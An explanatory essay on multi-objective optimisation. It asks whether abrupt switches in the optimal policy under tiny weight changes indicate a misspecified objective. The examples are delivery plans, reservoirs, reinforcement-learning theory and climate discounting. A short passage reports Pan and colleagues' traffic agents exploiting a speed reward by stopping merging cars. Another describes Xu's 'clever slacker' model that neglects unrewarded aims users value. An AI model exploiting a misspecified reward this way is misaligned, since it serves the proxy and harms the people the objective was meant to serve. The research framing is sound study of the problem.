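# Sudden jumps in the optimal policy as evidence of a misspecified objective

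## Objectives, weights and sudden changes in the best policy

An optimiser is a procedure, usually a computer program, that searches for the way of acting that scores highest on a formal quantity called the objective. When people care about several things, whoever writes the objective has to give each one a numerical weight. Small changes in the weights often make no difference to the result, but sometimes a tiny change makes a completely different way of acting the best one. Is such a sudden switch evidence that the objective misstates what people value?

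The operators of a hydroelectric reservoir want electricity, water for irrigation and no floods. These aims conflict, because a full lake helps farmers in summer but leaves less room for storm water. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers commonly handle such a case. They penalise floods heavily, reward power output and penalise each period of unmet irrigation demand. Then they run the optimiser, look at the behaviour and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Suppose the best policy keeps the lake high all spring when the flood penalty is 1,000 points, but keeps it low when the penalty is 1,001. An engineer may well suspect that the penalties are badly chosen, but whether that suspicion is fair depends on what exactly changed between the two runs.

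### Rewards, policies and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions. Its standard model of a problem is the Markov decision process, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define by a few ingredients. There are states (the lake level and the season), actions (how far to open the gates), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the present state and action. Each step also brings a reward, which is just a number. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value of

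r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

When there are several aims, the reward at each step is a list of numbers, one per aim, and so is a policy's expected total reward. These lists have no natural ranking, since one policy may generate more power but cause more floods than another. An aggregation rule turns each list into a single score. The most common rule is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, which multiplies each aim's expected total by a positive weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1.

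Sometimes the weights are set externally. In one of Roijers and colleagues' examples, the objectives are the kilos of each mineral a mine produces and the weights are the day's prices, so the score is money. In their other example, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, and a planner may have no good way to put a number on the loss. The available evidence about people's values is then consistent with a range of weights, and that range is the weight uncertainty.

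If one policy does at least as well as another on every aim and better on at least one, it should rank higher under any reasonable rule, so comparing the two requires no weights. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats in this way. When moving from one policy to another along the front, a gain on one aim means a loss on another, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

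### Three plans for speed and safety

A delivery service must choose one of three plans for its vans, and it scores each plan on speed and safety. Plan A gets 10 for speed and 0 for safety, or (10, 0). Plan B gets (0, 10), and plan C gets (4, 4). If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is 4 for any w.

| Weight on speed (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best plan |
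|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | B |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | B |
| 0.499 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B tie |
| 0.501 | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4 | A |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 4 | A |

B is best when w is below 0.5, and A is best when it is above. Hayes and colleagues warn engineers that doubling the weight on power output will not in general double the power, and the table shows an extreme case of this. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.45 more than quadruples the weight on speed but has no effect on speed, while raising it from 0.499 to 0.501 increases speed to its maximum.

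C never wins, because the better of A and B always scores at least 5. C is still on the Pareto front, because A is less safe and B is slower. Emmerich and Deutz (2025) explain in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* that when the front bends inwards between its ends, a weighted sum can reach only the extreme solutions, whatever the weights. The front in Roijers and colleagues' mine example has the same shape. The mine's owner may prefer a site with some of both minerals to either of two richer sites with one mineral each, perhaps to keep different clients happy, but no set of prices reproduces that preference. Someone can likewise have a coherent preference for C that no weighted sum of speed and safety can express.

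However, the service could toss a coin each morning to choose between A and B. Its average would be (5, 5), which beats C on both aims. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that the achievable averages form a convex set, one with no dents, when policies may randomise. Without randomising, a weighted sum can miss options on the front. Whether randomising is acceptable depends on the people affected. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. This example assumes that the delivery service has to pick one plan and keep to it.

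### Parameter, policy and score

When w rises from 0.499 to 0.501, the optimal policy switches from B to A, the biggest change the three plans allow. Yet the best score barely changes, dipping from 5.01 to 5 and then returning to 5.01.

A jump here is a large change in the optimal *policy* caused by an arbitrarily small change in a weight or other parameter. The best available score does not jump. Each plan's score is a straight line when plotted against w, and the best available score follows whichever line is highest, so it has a corner at w = 0.5 but no break.

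The contrast also holds for Markov decision processes in general, under mild continuity conditions (Xu, 2025, *The Policy Cliff*). If two reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, the best achievable values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. The optimal policy has no such guarantee. When two actions score almost equally under the stated objective, a very small change in reward can change which one is optimal. Xu calls such shifts "not inherently undesirable", since a designer can use a small extra reward to steer behaviour on purpose.

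A policy's regret under a given objective is the amount by which its score falls short of the best available score. At w = 0.501, a service that stays with plan B has a regret of 0.02. Regret depends on the objective, so a choice with almost no regret under the stated objective may have a large regret under people's actual values.

Some changes in the best policy are too small to count as jumps. A fourth plan, (9.9, 0.2), would overtake A when w drops below two thirds, but the vans would drive almost exactly as before. We have to judge from the outcomes how different two policies must be for a switch to count as large, because the mathematics does not determine this.

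Like the weights, the discount factor can produce a jump, because it combines rewards at different times into one score. The better choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later changes at γ = 0.5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that in deterministic environments such changes are possible exactly when the environment can force a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

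Other abrupt changes in the best policy look similar but have a different cause. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives two toy examples. In the first, the reward is c times the agent's position, so the best direction is right when c is positive and left when c is negative. A small change in c affects the best direction only around c = 0. In the second, a treadmill lies between the agent and a reward of 10, and a reward of 1 lies in the opposite direction. An agent faster than the treadmill should go for the 10, and a slower agent should go for the 1. Here the policy changes because a fact about the world has changed, while the reward stays the same. Leaving discounting aside, the best achievable score drops from 10 to 1 when the policy changes, whereas in the delivery example it barely changes.

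Behaviour can also change abruptly when the optimiser improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained neural networks to control some of the cars in a traffic simulation and rewarded high average speed, although the true aim was short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the highway. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars, which kept other traffic moving fast but left some passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Only the size of the network varied, so the result concerns how well an optimiser exploits a fixed objective. It does not directly show how the optimal policy responds to a weight.

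### Misspecification, and what would count as evidence of it

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes misspecification as the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented. An objective is misspecified if it ranks policies differently from the values its designers meant it to express, so an inexact weight can be harmless. For example, if the delivery service uses w = 0.7 where its customers' true weight is 0.8, the order is A, then C, then B in both cases.

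A misweighted objective includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance. Pan and colleagues' example is a traffic objective that penalises acceleration too little and so undercounts carbon emissions. An objective can also omit an aim, as in their epidemic simulation, where one reward covers health and the economy but ignores the political cost of restrictions. It can also reward something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a reward learned from human preferences as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people really find acceptable, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the data, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward tracks q. Nobody can determine α from the reward alone, which is why indirect signs are of interest, and a jump in the optimal policy might be one.

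Even if misspecified objectives often produce jumps, a jump is a sign of misspecification only if sound objectives produce them less often. This follows from the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states that evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if the evidence is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. An Alignment Forum entry edited by So8res uses a murder as an example. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs. White with probability 5%, a knife wound favours Plum by 5 to 1.

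How strongly a jump suggests a misspecified objective depends on how much more often misspecified objectives show jumps than sound ones do. In an invented example, an engineer starts out 30% confident that an objective is misspecified, and 60% of misspecified objectives show a jump. If 50% of sound objectives show one too, the ratio of the two rates is 1.2, and seeing a jump should raise the engineer's confidence only to 34%. If 6% of sound objectives do, the ratio is 10 and confidence should rise to 81%. Even a well-estimated ratio needs careful interpretation. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that the philosopher Ian Hacking came to doubt that a given ratio means the same degree of support in every application.

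The ratio also depends on which observation is used. In the delivery example, anyone who tries every weight from 0 to 1 will find the switch at 0.5, whether the customers' true weight is 0.3 or 0.7. Finding the switch therefore has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence about whether the service chose the right weight. Learning that the chosen weight is right beside the switch is a different observation, and its ratio has to be estimated separately.

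Sound objectives can produce jumps. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that minimises total monetary cost, including pollution credits whose price changes daily. When the price passes the point at which two plans cost the same, the cheapest plan changes suddenly, even though the objective is still the one the operator wanted. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an investor with two options, each with an expected profit of 8. One can lose at most 10 and the other can lose 20. An investor who cannot afford to lose more than 15 has a good reason to avoid the larger loss, but that reason would disappear as soon as the limit rose past 20.

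The disagreement about jumps is mainly over the size of the likelihood ratio and over which jumps count for or against misspecification. Some hold that a jump reveals a fault, because people's values seldom reverse in response to a tiny change, and an objective whose best policy does so has probably left something out or weighted it wrongly. Others regard jumps as a by-product of optimisation, since choosing a single winner among distinct options produces sudden switches whether or not the objective is sound. A third view is that some jumps reflect a real threshold in values, such as the investor's limit or a strict priority of one aim over another, so an objective without the jump would be mistaken.

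## The case that a jump reveals a faulty objective

Xu comes closest to explicitly inferring a fault from a jump. Xu calls the continuity of the map from rewards to optimal policies a "critical diagnostic" of whether a language model trained by reinforcement learning is robust and trustworthy. Xu also traces brittle behaviour to cases where several strategies are nearly optimal under a flawed or incomplete reward. However, this explains jumps by flaws in the reward, while someone who has just seen a jump needs to infer the flaw from it.

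A fuller case for the view has four parts: designers know weights only roughly, people's trade-offs are mostly gradual, weighted sums leave out diminishing returns, and incomplete rewards leave many policies tied. Only the last argument is Xu's. The others are reconstructions, although economists have long used an argument similar to the one about gradual trade-offs.

### How precisely designers know the weights

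Suppose the delivery service surveys its customers and estimates the weight on speed at 0.501, with an error of up to 0.05 either way. If every value from 0.451 to 0.551 is equally likely, there is a 49% chance that the true weight is below 0.5, in which case the customers would be better off with plan B (all safety) than plan A (all speed). The optimiser returns A regardless. The evidence hardly favours either plan, so the choice depends on sampling noise. A survey of slightly different customers might have given 0.499, and the optimiser would have returned B.

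If the estimate were 0.7 with the same error, A would be best across the whole range. A jump inside the weight uncertainty raises the chance of choosing the wrong plan from zero to almost half. The wrong plan can also score much worse than the right one. At a true weight of 0.451, A scores 4.51 and B scores 5.49, so choosing A means a regret of nearly a full point. If the best plan changed gradually with the weight, the same survey error would only make the vans slightly too fast or slightly too cautious.

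Taking the uncertainty into account does not necessarily help. Each plan's score is linear in w, so averaging it over the range gives the same result as using the middle value, and A still wins by 0.02. A more cautious service might compare the plans by their lowest scores within the range, which are 4.51 for A, 4.49 for B and 4 for C, so A wins again. The compromise plan C would win this test only if the survey error were more than about 0.1.

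The error may be larger than designers expect, especially if they estimate values from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how preferences lead to actions (for example, that people usually choose the best action available). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when this model is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They proved that, for the standard behavioural models, if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very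 large.

The result for the discount factor γ comes from adding 0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to every reward, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. When γ = 0.9, these additions cancel along any path except for the Φ of the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When γ = 0.91, about a hundredth of Φ is left over at each step, which can outweigh the original reward if Φ is in the millions. Two reward functions can therefore produce identical behaviour at one discount factor and rank policies very differently at another.

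These are worst cases and do not show that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards might avoid some of these errors, and a designer estimating a single weight between speed and safety has already restricted the set a great deal. In two of the standard models, a wrong assumption about how randomly people choose is also harmless, because it does not affect the inferred ranking.

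The argument from rough weights is sound, but it doesn't establish that a jump reveals a faulty objective. An objective with a 49% chance of picking the wrong plan is still slightly more likely to pick the right one, and a larger survey might confirm the weight of 0.501. The designer has learned only that the present evidence can't settle the choice between the plans. If the margin of error is very wide, the designer has reason to distrust the weights even if nobody has noticed a jump.

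### Gradual trade-offs and missing compromises

Someone who starts to care slightly more about speed would normally accept slightly more risk to get it. Few people would endorse switching from the safest plan to the fastest because a weight changed in the third decimal place. If an objective's optimal policy jumps this way, the argument goes, the objective does not describe how people value speed and safety.

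The weak step in the argument is inferring that choices should change gradually because values do. A service that can run only plan A or plan B has to switch at some point, even if its customers' concern for safety changes gradually. Near the switch, the customers would consider the plans about equally good, and the objective would score them about equally, so the customers may find the switch unimportant rather than wrong.

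When customers would prefer the compromise plan C (4 for each aim), the jump from B to A is a symptom of a real fault in the objective, because no weighted sum selects C.

A common cause of this fault is that the objective ignores diminishing returns, where each extra unit of something matters less than the one before. A weighted sum counts the tenth point of speed as much as the first. Suppose instead that the value of each aim is the square root of its score. Then A is worth 3.16w, B is worth 3.16(1 − w), and C is worth 2 at every weight.

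| Weight on speed (w) | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.21 | 2 | B |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 2 | C |
| 0.499 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 | C |
| 0.501 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 | C |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 2 | C |
| 0.7 | 2.21 | 0.95 | 2 | A |

C is now the optimal plan when w is between about 0.37 and 0.63, so the jump at 0.5 disappears. Two smaller jumps replace it, one from B to C and one from C to A, because the service still has only three plans.

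The effect is clearer if the service can choose any speed x from 0 to 10 and gets 10 − x for safety. The plain weighted sum still jumps from no speed to full speed at w = 0.5. With square roots, the best speed is

x = 10w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

which rises only from 4.98 to 5.02 as w goes from 0.499 to 0.501. If people's values do have diminishing returns of this kind, the jump was entirely a product of leaving them out.

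A sound objective can also produce a jump, though. Some values are proportional. For example, a small mine selling at the market price earns as much from its tenth tonne as from its first. Diminishing returns can also be present but too mild to prevent a jump. If the service raises each score to the power 0.8 instead of taking the square root (the power 0.5), C is worth 3.03, while A and B are each worth 3.15 at w = 0.5. C is never the best plan, so the optimum still jumps from one extreme to the other. C is best at some weight only if the power is below about 0.76. A designer who sees the jump would do better to ask the customers whether they prefer C, since their answer is more direct evidence about the objective than the jump is.

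### Judging an objective by the policy it recommends

The argument from gradual trade-offs rejects an objective because people could not accept what it recommends. Economists have used this method openly since at least the 1960s, when Tjalling Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, applied it to the balance between present and future generations. He maximised several mathematical criteria in a simple model of production and population growth to see what each would lead to, and called these exercises "logical experiments". He thought the problem too unfamiliar for anyone to choose a criterion comfortably before knowing its consequences.

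Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting Climate Change*, used the same method against the Stern Review, the 2006 report on the economics of climate change that called for strong and immediate action. The Review's objective adds up the well-being of all generations. Its two ethical parameters are δ, the rate at which it discounts the well-being of later generations, and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The value of consuming C is C^(1−η)/(1 − η), or the logarithm of C when η = 1. A plain sum corresponds to η = 0, and the square roots in the delivery example correspond to η = 0.5. Stern chose δ = 0.1% a year and η = 1.

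Dasgupta tried these values in an economy where all wealth earns a fixed return r. The best share of output to save is then approximately

(r − δ) / (ηr)

With a return of 4% a year, Stern's values imply that people should save about 97% of output. The figure falls to 49% if η is 2, 32% if η is 3 and 24% if η is 4. Dasgupta calls 97% absurdly high, because the present generation would give up almost everything for descendants who will be far richer. He recommends an η of 2 to 3, or perhaps more. The Cato Institute (2006) quotes an earlier comment by Dasgupta comparing the implied rate with Britain's actual savings ratio of about 15%.

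Stern replied that the 97% comes from a very artificial model. Dasgupta accepted this but argued that in large, realistic models nobody can tell which parameter produces which result. Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* distinguishes two standards by which a saving rate can be too high. Dasgupta's objection is about how much people ought to save, and the economist Martin Weitzman's is about how much they do save. Dasgupta's bears on whether an objective matches people's considered values, but Weitzman's does so only if people's behaviour is a good guide to those values.

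In Dasgupta's model, the best saving rate varies smoothly with η, so Stern's parameters do not produce a jump. Raising η from 1 to 1.001 lowers the rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, although the rate is very sensitive to η over the range that economists debate. Dasgupta objects to the 97% rate itself, and the objection would be just as strong if the rate stayed at 97% for every nearby value of η.

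The model does have a true break at δ = 0. With η = 1, the best saving rate approaches 100% as δ falls towards zero, but at exactly zero there is no best plan, because saving everything forever would leave every generation with nothing to consume. Koopmans's model has a similar limit, since zero is the smallest discount rate for which an optimal path exists. Giving every individual equal weight in a population that grows forever amounts to using a negative rate, so this apparently fair principle has no best policy. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future places mathematical limits on ethical thought.

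A commentator in the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* accepted Koopmans's mathematics but called this conclusion fallacious. The commentator argued that if time also ran back without a beginning, only a rate of zero would work in a stationary economy. By Koopmans's reasoning, people would then have no choice of discount rate. The exchange suggests that a break can come from a modelling convenience, such as an infinite horizon, rather than from anything people value. Neither break is a jump from one optimal policy to another, because there is no optimal policy on one side of the break.

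These cases support testing an objective by the policy it recommends, but not treating a jump as a fault in itself. They also show that a fault can be hard to repair once found. Setting η = 3 gives a saving rate that looks reasonable, but it also implies that a 1% loss for someone living on $360 a year is as bad as a 93% loss for someone living on $36,000, which Dasgupta concedes may feel unreasonable. He suspects that a single constant is being used for too many purposes and suggests letting η rise with consumption. If he is right, the fault is in the form of the aggregation rule, and no constant value of η would fully correct it.

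### Rewards that leave policies tied

Xu's argument about incomplete rewards does concern true jumps. Suppose a language model earns a reward only for correct answers, while its users also want answers in the format they asked for. The true reward is then the training reward plus a missing part:

R_true = R_train + R_missing

A "clever slacker" is a policy that is optimal for the training reward but neglects the part of the true reward missing from it. Xu proves that such a policy falls short on the true reward if it can reach a situation where some action is also optimal under the training reward and does better on the missing part than the policy's usual behaviour. Switching to this action leaves the training reward unchanged and gains something that users value. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 in any format and users value the right format at 0.3, correct answers in the wrong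 and right formats both get a training reward of 1, but their true values are 1 and 1.3.

Xu describes the slacker as taking the path of least resistance, but when two answers earn exactly the same training reward, that reward doesn't favour the lazier one. Developers commonly add a penalty for departing from how the model behaved before reinforcement learning, and Xu notes that this penalty breaks the tie. The model may then keep its earlier format, whether or not users like it.

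Ties also make jumps easy to produce. In the example, a bonus of 0.001 for the requested format would make it the only optimal choice, so the best policy would change abruptly. A designer who sees such a small bonus cause this jump learns that the original reward did not depend on format. If users care about format, the reward is faulty because it omits that aim.

The jump cannot show whether users care which option the model chooses. Xu assumes that something is missing from the reward and derives the shortfall from that assumption, so the proof cannot show that anything is missing. Two synonyms may earn equal reward because nobody minds which one the model uses. A tiny bonus for one would cause an equally abrupt switch, and no one would be worse off.

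The strength of Xu's argument also depends on which number the designer changed. Two answers that score the same on every aim in the objective stay tied whatever the weights, so only a new term can separate them. Plans A and B, by contrast, differ on both speed and safety and tie only at w = 0.5. The argument therefore applies most directly to jumps that appear when a designer adds a small reward for something new. A jump caused by adjusting an existing weight gives much less reason to suspect an omitted aim.

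## The case that jumps come from optimisation, not from values

The public transport system that responds to the price of pollution credits has a sound objective, yet its cheapest plan changes suddenly when the price passes a certain point. People who see jumps as a by-product of optimisation generalise from cases like this, arguing that a jump is stronger evidence about the available options than about whether the objective is right. Their case rests mostly on mathematics that holds for any objective, sound or faulty.

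### Why the best score bends while the best plan switches

In the delivery example, each plan's score changes linearly with the weight on speed. Ingebrand and colleagues likewise note that when a reward is built from several components, changing it linearly also changes the value of a given policy linearly. They say the value of the optimal policy does not follow this pattern, because the policy itself can change.

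A delivery plan's score is

safety + w × (speed − safety)

so the slope of its line is its speed minus its safety. Plan B (all safety) has a slope of −10, the compromise plan C (4 for each aim) has a slope of 0, and plan A (all speed) has a slope of 10. The best available score, which follows the highest line, is convex, meaning that it only ever bends upwards. As w rises, the winning line can give way only to a steeper one. The best plan therefore moves in one direction, from safer to faster, and never back.

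The corner at w = 0.5 also shows how large the jump is, because a sharper corner means a bigger jump. The slope is speed minus safety, so its change from −10 to 10 means that speed minus safety jumps by 20.

The same is true of a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. For any weighted sum, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in a given state. If the reservoir model has ten lake levels, four seasons and three gate settings, there are 3⁴⁰ deterministic policies, or about 12 billion billion. Because this number is still finite, the best deterministic policy cannot change gradually. If one policy is best at w = 0.1 and a different one at w = 0.9, the best policy must switch somewhere in between, whatever people value.

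Many of these switches will be too small to count as jumps. In the delivery example, the slope of the best score goes from −10 to 10 as w goes from 0 to 1, so the changes in slope at the corners must add up to 20. A single switch would change speed minus safety by the full 20, while a hundred equal switches would change it by only 0.2 each. Ingebrand and colleagues expect breaks to be sparse in practice, with the optimal policy usually changing little when the reward does. They acknowledge that someone could contrive an exception but say they have not seen one.

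The number of switches affects what an engineer should conclude from finding one nearby. If the only switch is at 0.5, 2% of the possible weights lie within 0.01 of it. If a hundred switches are evenly spaced, every weight is within about 0.005 of one. In a problem with many policies, it is therefore unremarkable for a weight to be close to a switch, even if that weight is exactly right. Fewer weights are close to a large switch, because with a total of 20, only a few switches can be large.

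### Every jump passes through a tie

Berge's maximum theorem extends the argument beyond straight lines and finite lists of plans. If the score varies continuously with both the option and the parameter, and the set of options is fixed, closed and bounded, then the best score varies continuously with the parameter.

The theorem guarantees less about the options that achieve the best score. If an option remains best as the parameter approaches some value, it is still best, or tied for best, at that value. Mathematicians call this property upper hemi-continuity. But an option that is tied for best at that value can stop being best as soon as the parameter moves past it. In the delivery example, the set of best plans is {B} just below 0.5, {A, B} at 0.5 and {A} just above it.

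It follows that the optimal policy can jump only where the old and new policies score equally under the objective. A policy that scored far worse just before the jump cannot suddenly become the best. The theorem does not cover the earlier treadmill example, where the best score did drop suddenly. In that example, the score of one fixed policy, heading over the treadmill, changes abruptly when the agent becomes faster than the treadmill.

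Xu applies Berge's theorem to reinforcement learning, using optimal action values. An action's optimal value is the expected total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The earlier limit on changes in the best achievable score also applies to every optimal action value. A reward change of at most ε changes each value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because it can add at most ε at the present step, γε at the next, γ²ε at the one after, and so on.

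From this bound we can work out how much error a policy can tolerate. Suppose that in every state the best action beats the second best by at least g. A change in the reward can lower the value of the best action by ε/(1 − γ) and raise its rival's by the same amount, so the policy stays the same as long as

ε < g(1 − γ)/2

With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, reward errors below 0.05 do not change the optimal policy. Xu proves more generally, including for continuous ranges of actions, that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if the best action is unique in every state and remains unique for all nearby reward functions.

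Ties remove this protection. Xu proves that if two actions tie for best in some state, there are arbitrarily small changes in the reward that make the policy switch. The proof works backwards from action values to rewards. Suppose both actions are worth 5 and the policy takes the first. Raise the value of the second to 5.001, leave the first at 5, and raise no other action by more than 0.001, so that actions which were worse before are still worse. Then find a reward function that produces these new values, using

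reward = action value − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

The first term on the right has changed by at most 0.001 and the second by at most 0.001γ, so with γ = 0.9 the reward has changed by at most 0.0019. The second action is now the only best one. The same result holds for any positive number smaller than 0.001, so an arbitrarily small change in the reward can change which action is best.

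Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't prevent jumps. If a policy picks each of m tied actions with equal probability and a tiny change makes one of them uniquely best, (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to that action at once, or half when two actions are tied.

Xu worries about faulty rewards, but the proof holds whether or not the original reward is right. Xu traces the instability to the "inherent discontinuity of optimization over a discrete action set", which would affect a perfect reward too. Xu contrasts language models with games such as Go and chess, where the reward is well defined, but the optimal policy can jump in those games as well. If a chess player cares only about winning and has two moves that both force a win, a bonus of 0.001 for one of them would make it the only optimal move, even though the original objective had left nothing out.

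The theorem guarantees that some tiny change in the reward would cause the optimal policy to switch, but an engineer who adjusts w may never make that change. The theorem allows the reward to change in any direction, while adjusting w changes it in only one. For example, policies that score the same on every stated aim stay tied whatever the weights.

### The options determine the size of the jump

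In the delivery example, we can change the size of the jump without changing anything about the customers. Suppose the service finds better routes, so that plan C offers 6 for speed and 6 for safety instead of 4 and 4. C now scores 6 at every weight. Plan A scores 10w, so it beats C only when w is above 0.6. Plan B scores 10(1 − w), so it beats C only when w is below 0.4.

| Plan C | Best plans as w rises | Weight at each switch | Change in speed minus safety |
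|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | B, then A | 0.5 | 20 |
| (5, 5) | B, then A (all three tie at 0.5) | 0.5 | 20 |
| (6, 6) | B, then C, then A | 0.4 and 0.6 | 10 and 10 |
| (8, 8) | B, then C, then A | 0.2 and 0.8 | 10 and 10 |

The customers' values and the aggregation rule are the same in every row. At (4, 4), C lies below the straight line joining A and B on a graph of speed against safety, so a weighted sum never selects it. At (6, 6), C lies above that line, and the single large jump at 0.5 becomes two smaller ones. An engineer who blames the jump in the first row on bad weights would have to explain why better routes split it into smaller jumps.

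When C is exactly on the line, at (5, 5), all three plans tie at w = 0.5. Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, analyses a larger problem of this kind, in which a solution is a string of zeros and ones. The first aim is to have as many ones as possible. The second is to have ones in some positions and zeros in the remaining k. The Pareto front has k + 1 points, all on a straight line. If the first aim has a weight above one half, the best string has ones in all k of those positions, and if the weight is below one half, it has zeros in all of them. At exactly one half, every way of filling them is equally good. An optimiser that returns one solution for each weight can therefore find at most three points on the front, whatever weights are used and however large k is.

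The reason is easier to see in a delivery problem that Zheng uses as motivation. Riders carry soup and other food that spills easily. On good roads, riders can be both fast and careful, but on poor roads they must choose between a direct route with spills and a slower detour. Suppose there are ten poor roads, and on each one the direct route gains one point for speed while the detour gains one point for quality. The best choice then changes on all ten roads at w = 0.5. The jump is large only because ten small, identical trade-offs switch together. If the detours gained different amounts of quality, from half a point to two points, the switches would be spread between w = 1/3 and w = 2/3.

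The optimal policy does not jump when the front curves smoothly outwards. If the possible combinations of speed and safety form a quarter circle of radius 10, the best speed rises only from about 7.06 to 7.09 as w goes from 0.499 to 0.501. Emmerich and Deutz state more generally that if a front has no inward dents, every point on it is optimal for a weighted sum with some set of positive weights, except points where the gain on one aim can be arbitrarily large relative to the loss on another.

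Emmerich and Deutz also work through a simple case where the front does bend inwards. Someone wants to enclose a large rectangle while using little fencing. Every square is on the Pareto front, because no other rectangle encloses as much land with the same length of fence. With equal weights on area and fencing, setting the derivatives to zero gives a square with sides of 2, but this is not a local optimum. The problem has no best solution, because doubling the sides of a square doubles the fencing but quadruples the area, so a large enough square can beat any given score.

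If we limit the sides to a length of 4, the problem does have a best solution, and a jump. A square with sides of length x then scores

wx² − (1 − w)4x

and this is always highest at one of the two ends of the range. When w is below 0.5, it is best to build nothing. When w is above 0.5, it is best to build the full 4 by 4 enclosure. At w = 0.5 these two options both score 0, and the compromise with sides of 2 scores −2, the lowest score of any square. The jump comes from the geometry of rectangles, and it would be there even if the owner really did value land and fencing in these proportions.

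### Other aggregation rules

Engineers have known since at least 1997, when Das and Dennis published a paper on the drawbacks of minimising weighted sums, that weighted sums miss compromises on fronts that bend inwards. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested how four aggregation rules behave on such a front. Frommann defined the front by a formula so that flaws in a search algorithm could not affect the comparison. Each design had two scores between 0 and 1, and lower was better. Frommann tried 99 settings of each rule's main parameter on 10,001 designs along the front.

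The weighted sum only ever chose one of the two end designs. The other rules could reach the interior:

- One rule minimised the larger of the two weighted costs, with a very small weighted sum added to break ties. Its choices covered almost the whole front.
- Another converted each cost into a satisfaction score and multiplied the scores together. A design with the worst possible value on either cost scored zero, so this rule avoided the ends and clustered around the balanced design.
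- The last used verbal rules about which designs count as desirable, tolerable or undesirable. When designs near a chosen reference point counted as desirable, its choices spread almost evenly along the front. When they counted only as tolerable, the rule always chose the same end.

Whether the weighted sum is at fault for the jump depends on what people value. In Frommann's example, the balanced design scores about 0.56 on both criteria, while each end design averages 0.5 (lower is better). For people who care about the average, the rules that select the balanced design therefore give a worse result. Frommann warns that choosing an aggregation rule is not "a neutral numerical post-processing step", because each rule builds in particular preferences. An engineer who changes the rule just to get a smoother response may introduce the kind of misspecification that the jump seemed to reveal.

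Changing the rule also doesn't remove jumps when there are only a few options. With the three delivery plans, for example, taking square roots replaced one large jump with two smaller ones.

### A jump in how to divide a resource

Jumps can also come from a parameter that is not a weight. Suppose an official must divide one unit of some resource between two people. If one person gets x, the other gets 1 − x, and the official scores the division by

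(x^ρ + (1 − x)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the aggregation parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) sets how the rule treats inequality. When ρ is below 1, the resource has diminishing returns, so the best division is equal. When ρ is above 1, each extra bit adds more than the one before, so it is best to give everything to one person, and it doesn't matter which.

| ρ | Score of an equal split | Score of giving everything to one person | Best division |
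|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.007 | 1 | Equal split |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Every division ties |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 1 | Everything to one person |

This jump happens because every division ties at ρ = 1, and moving ρ in either direction breaks the tie. It does not come from a short list of options, since the official can choose any x from 0 to 1. Although the two extreme policies are very different, their scores differ by only about 0.7% on either side of the switch.

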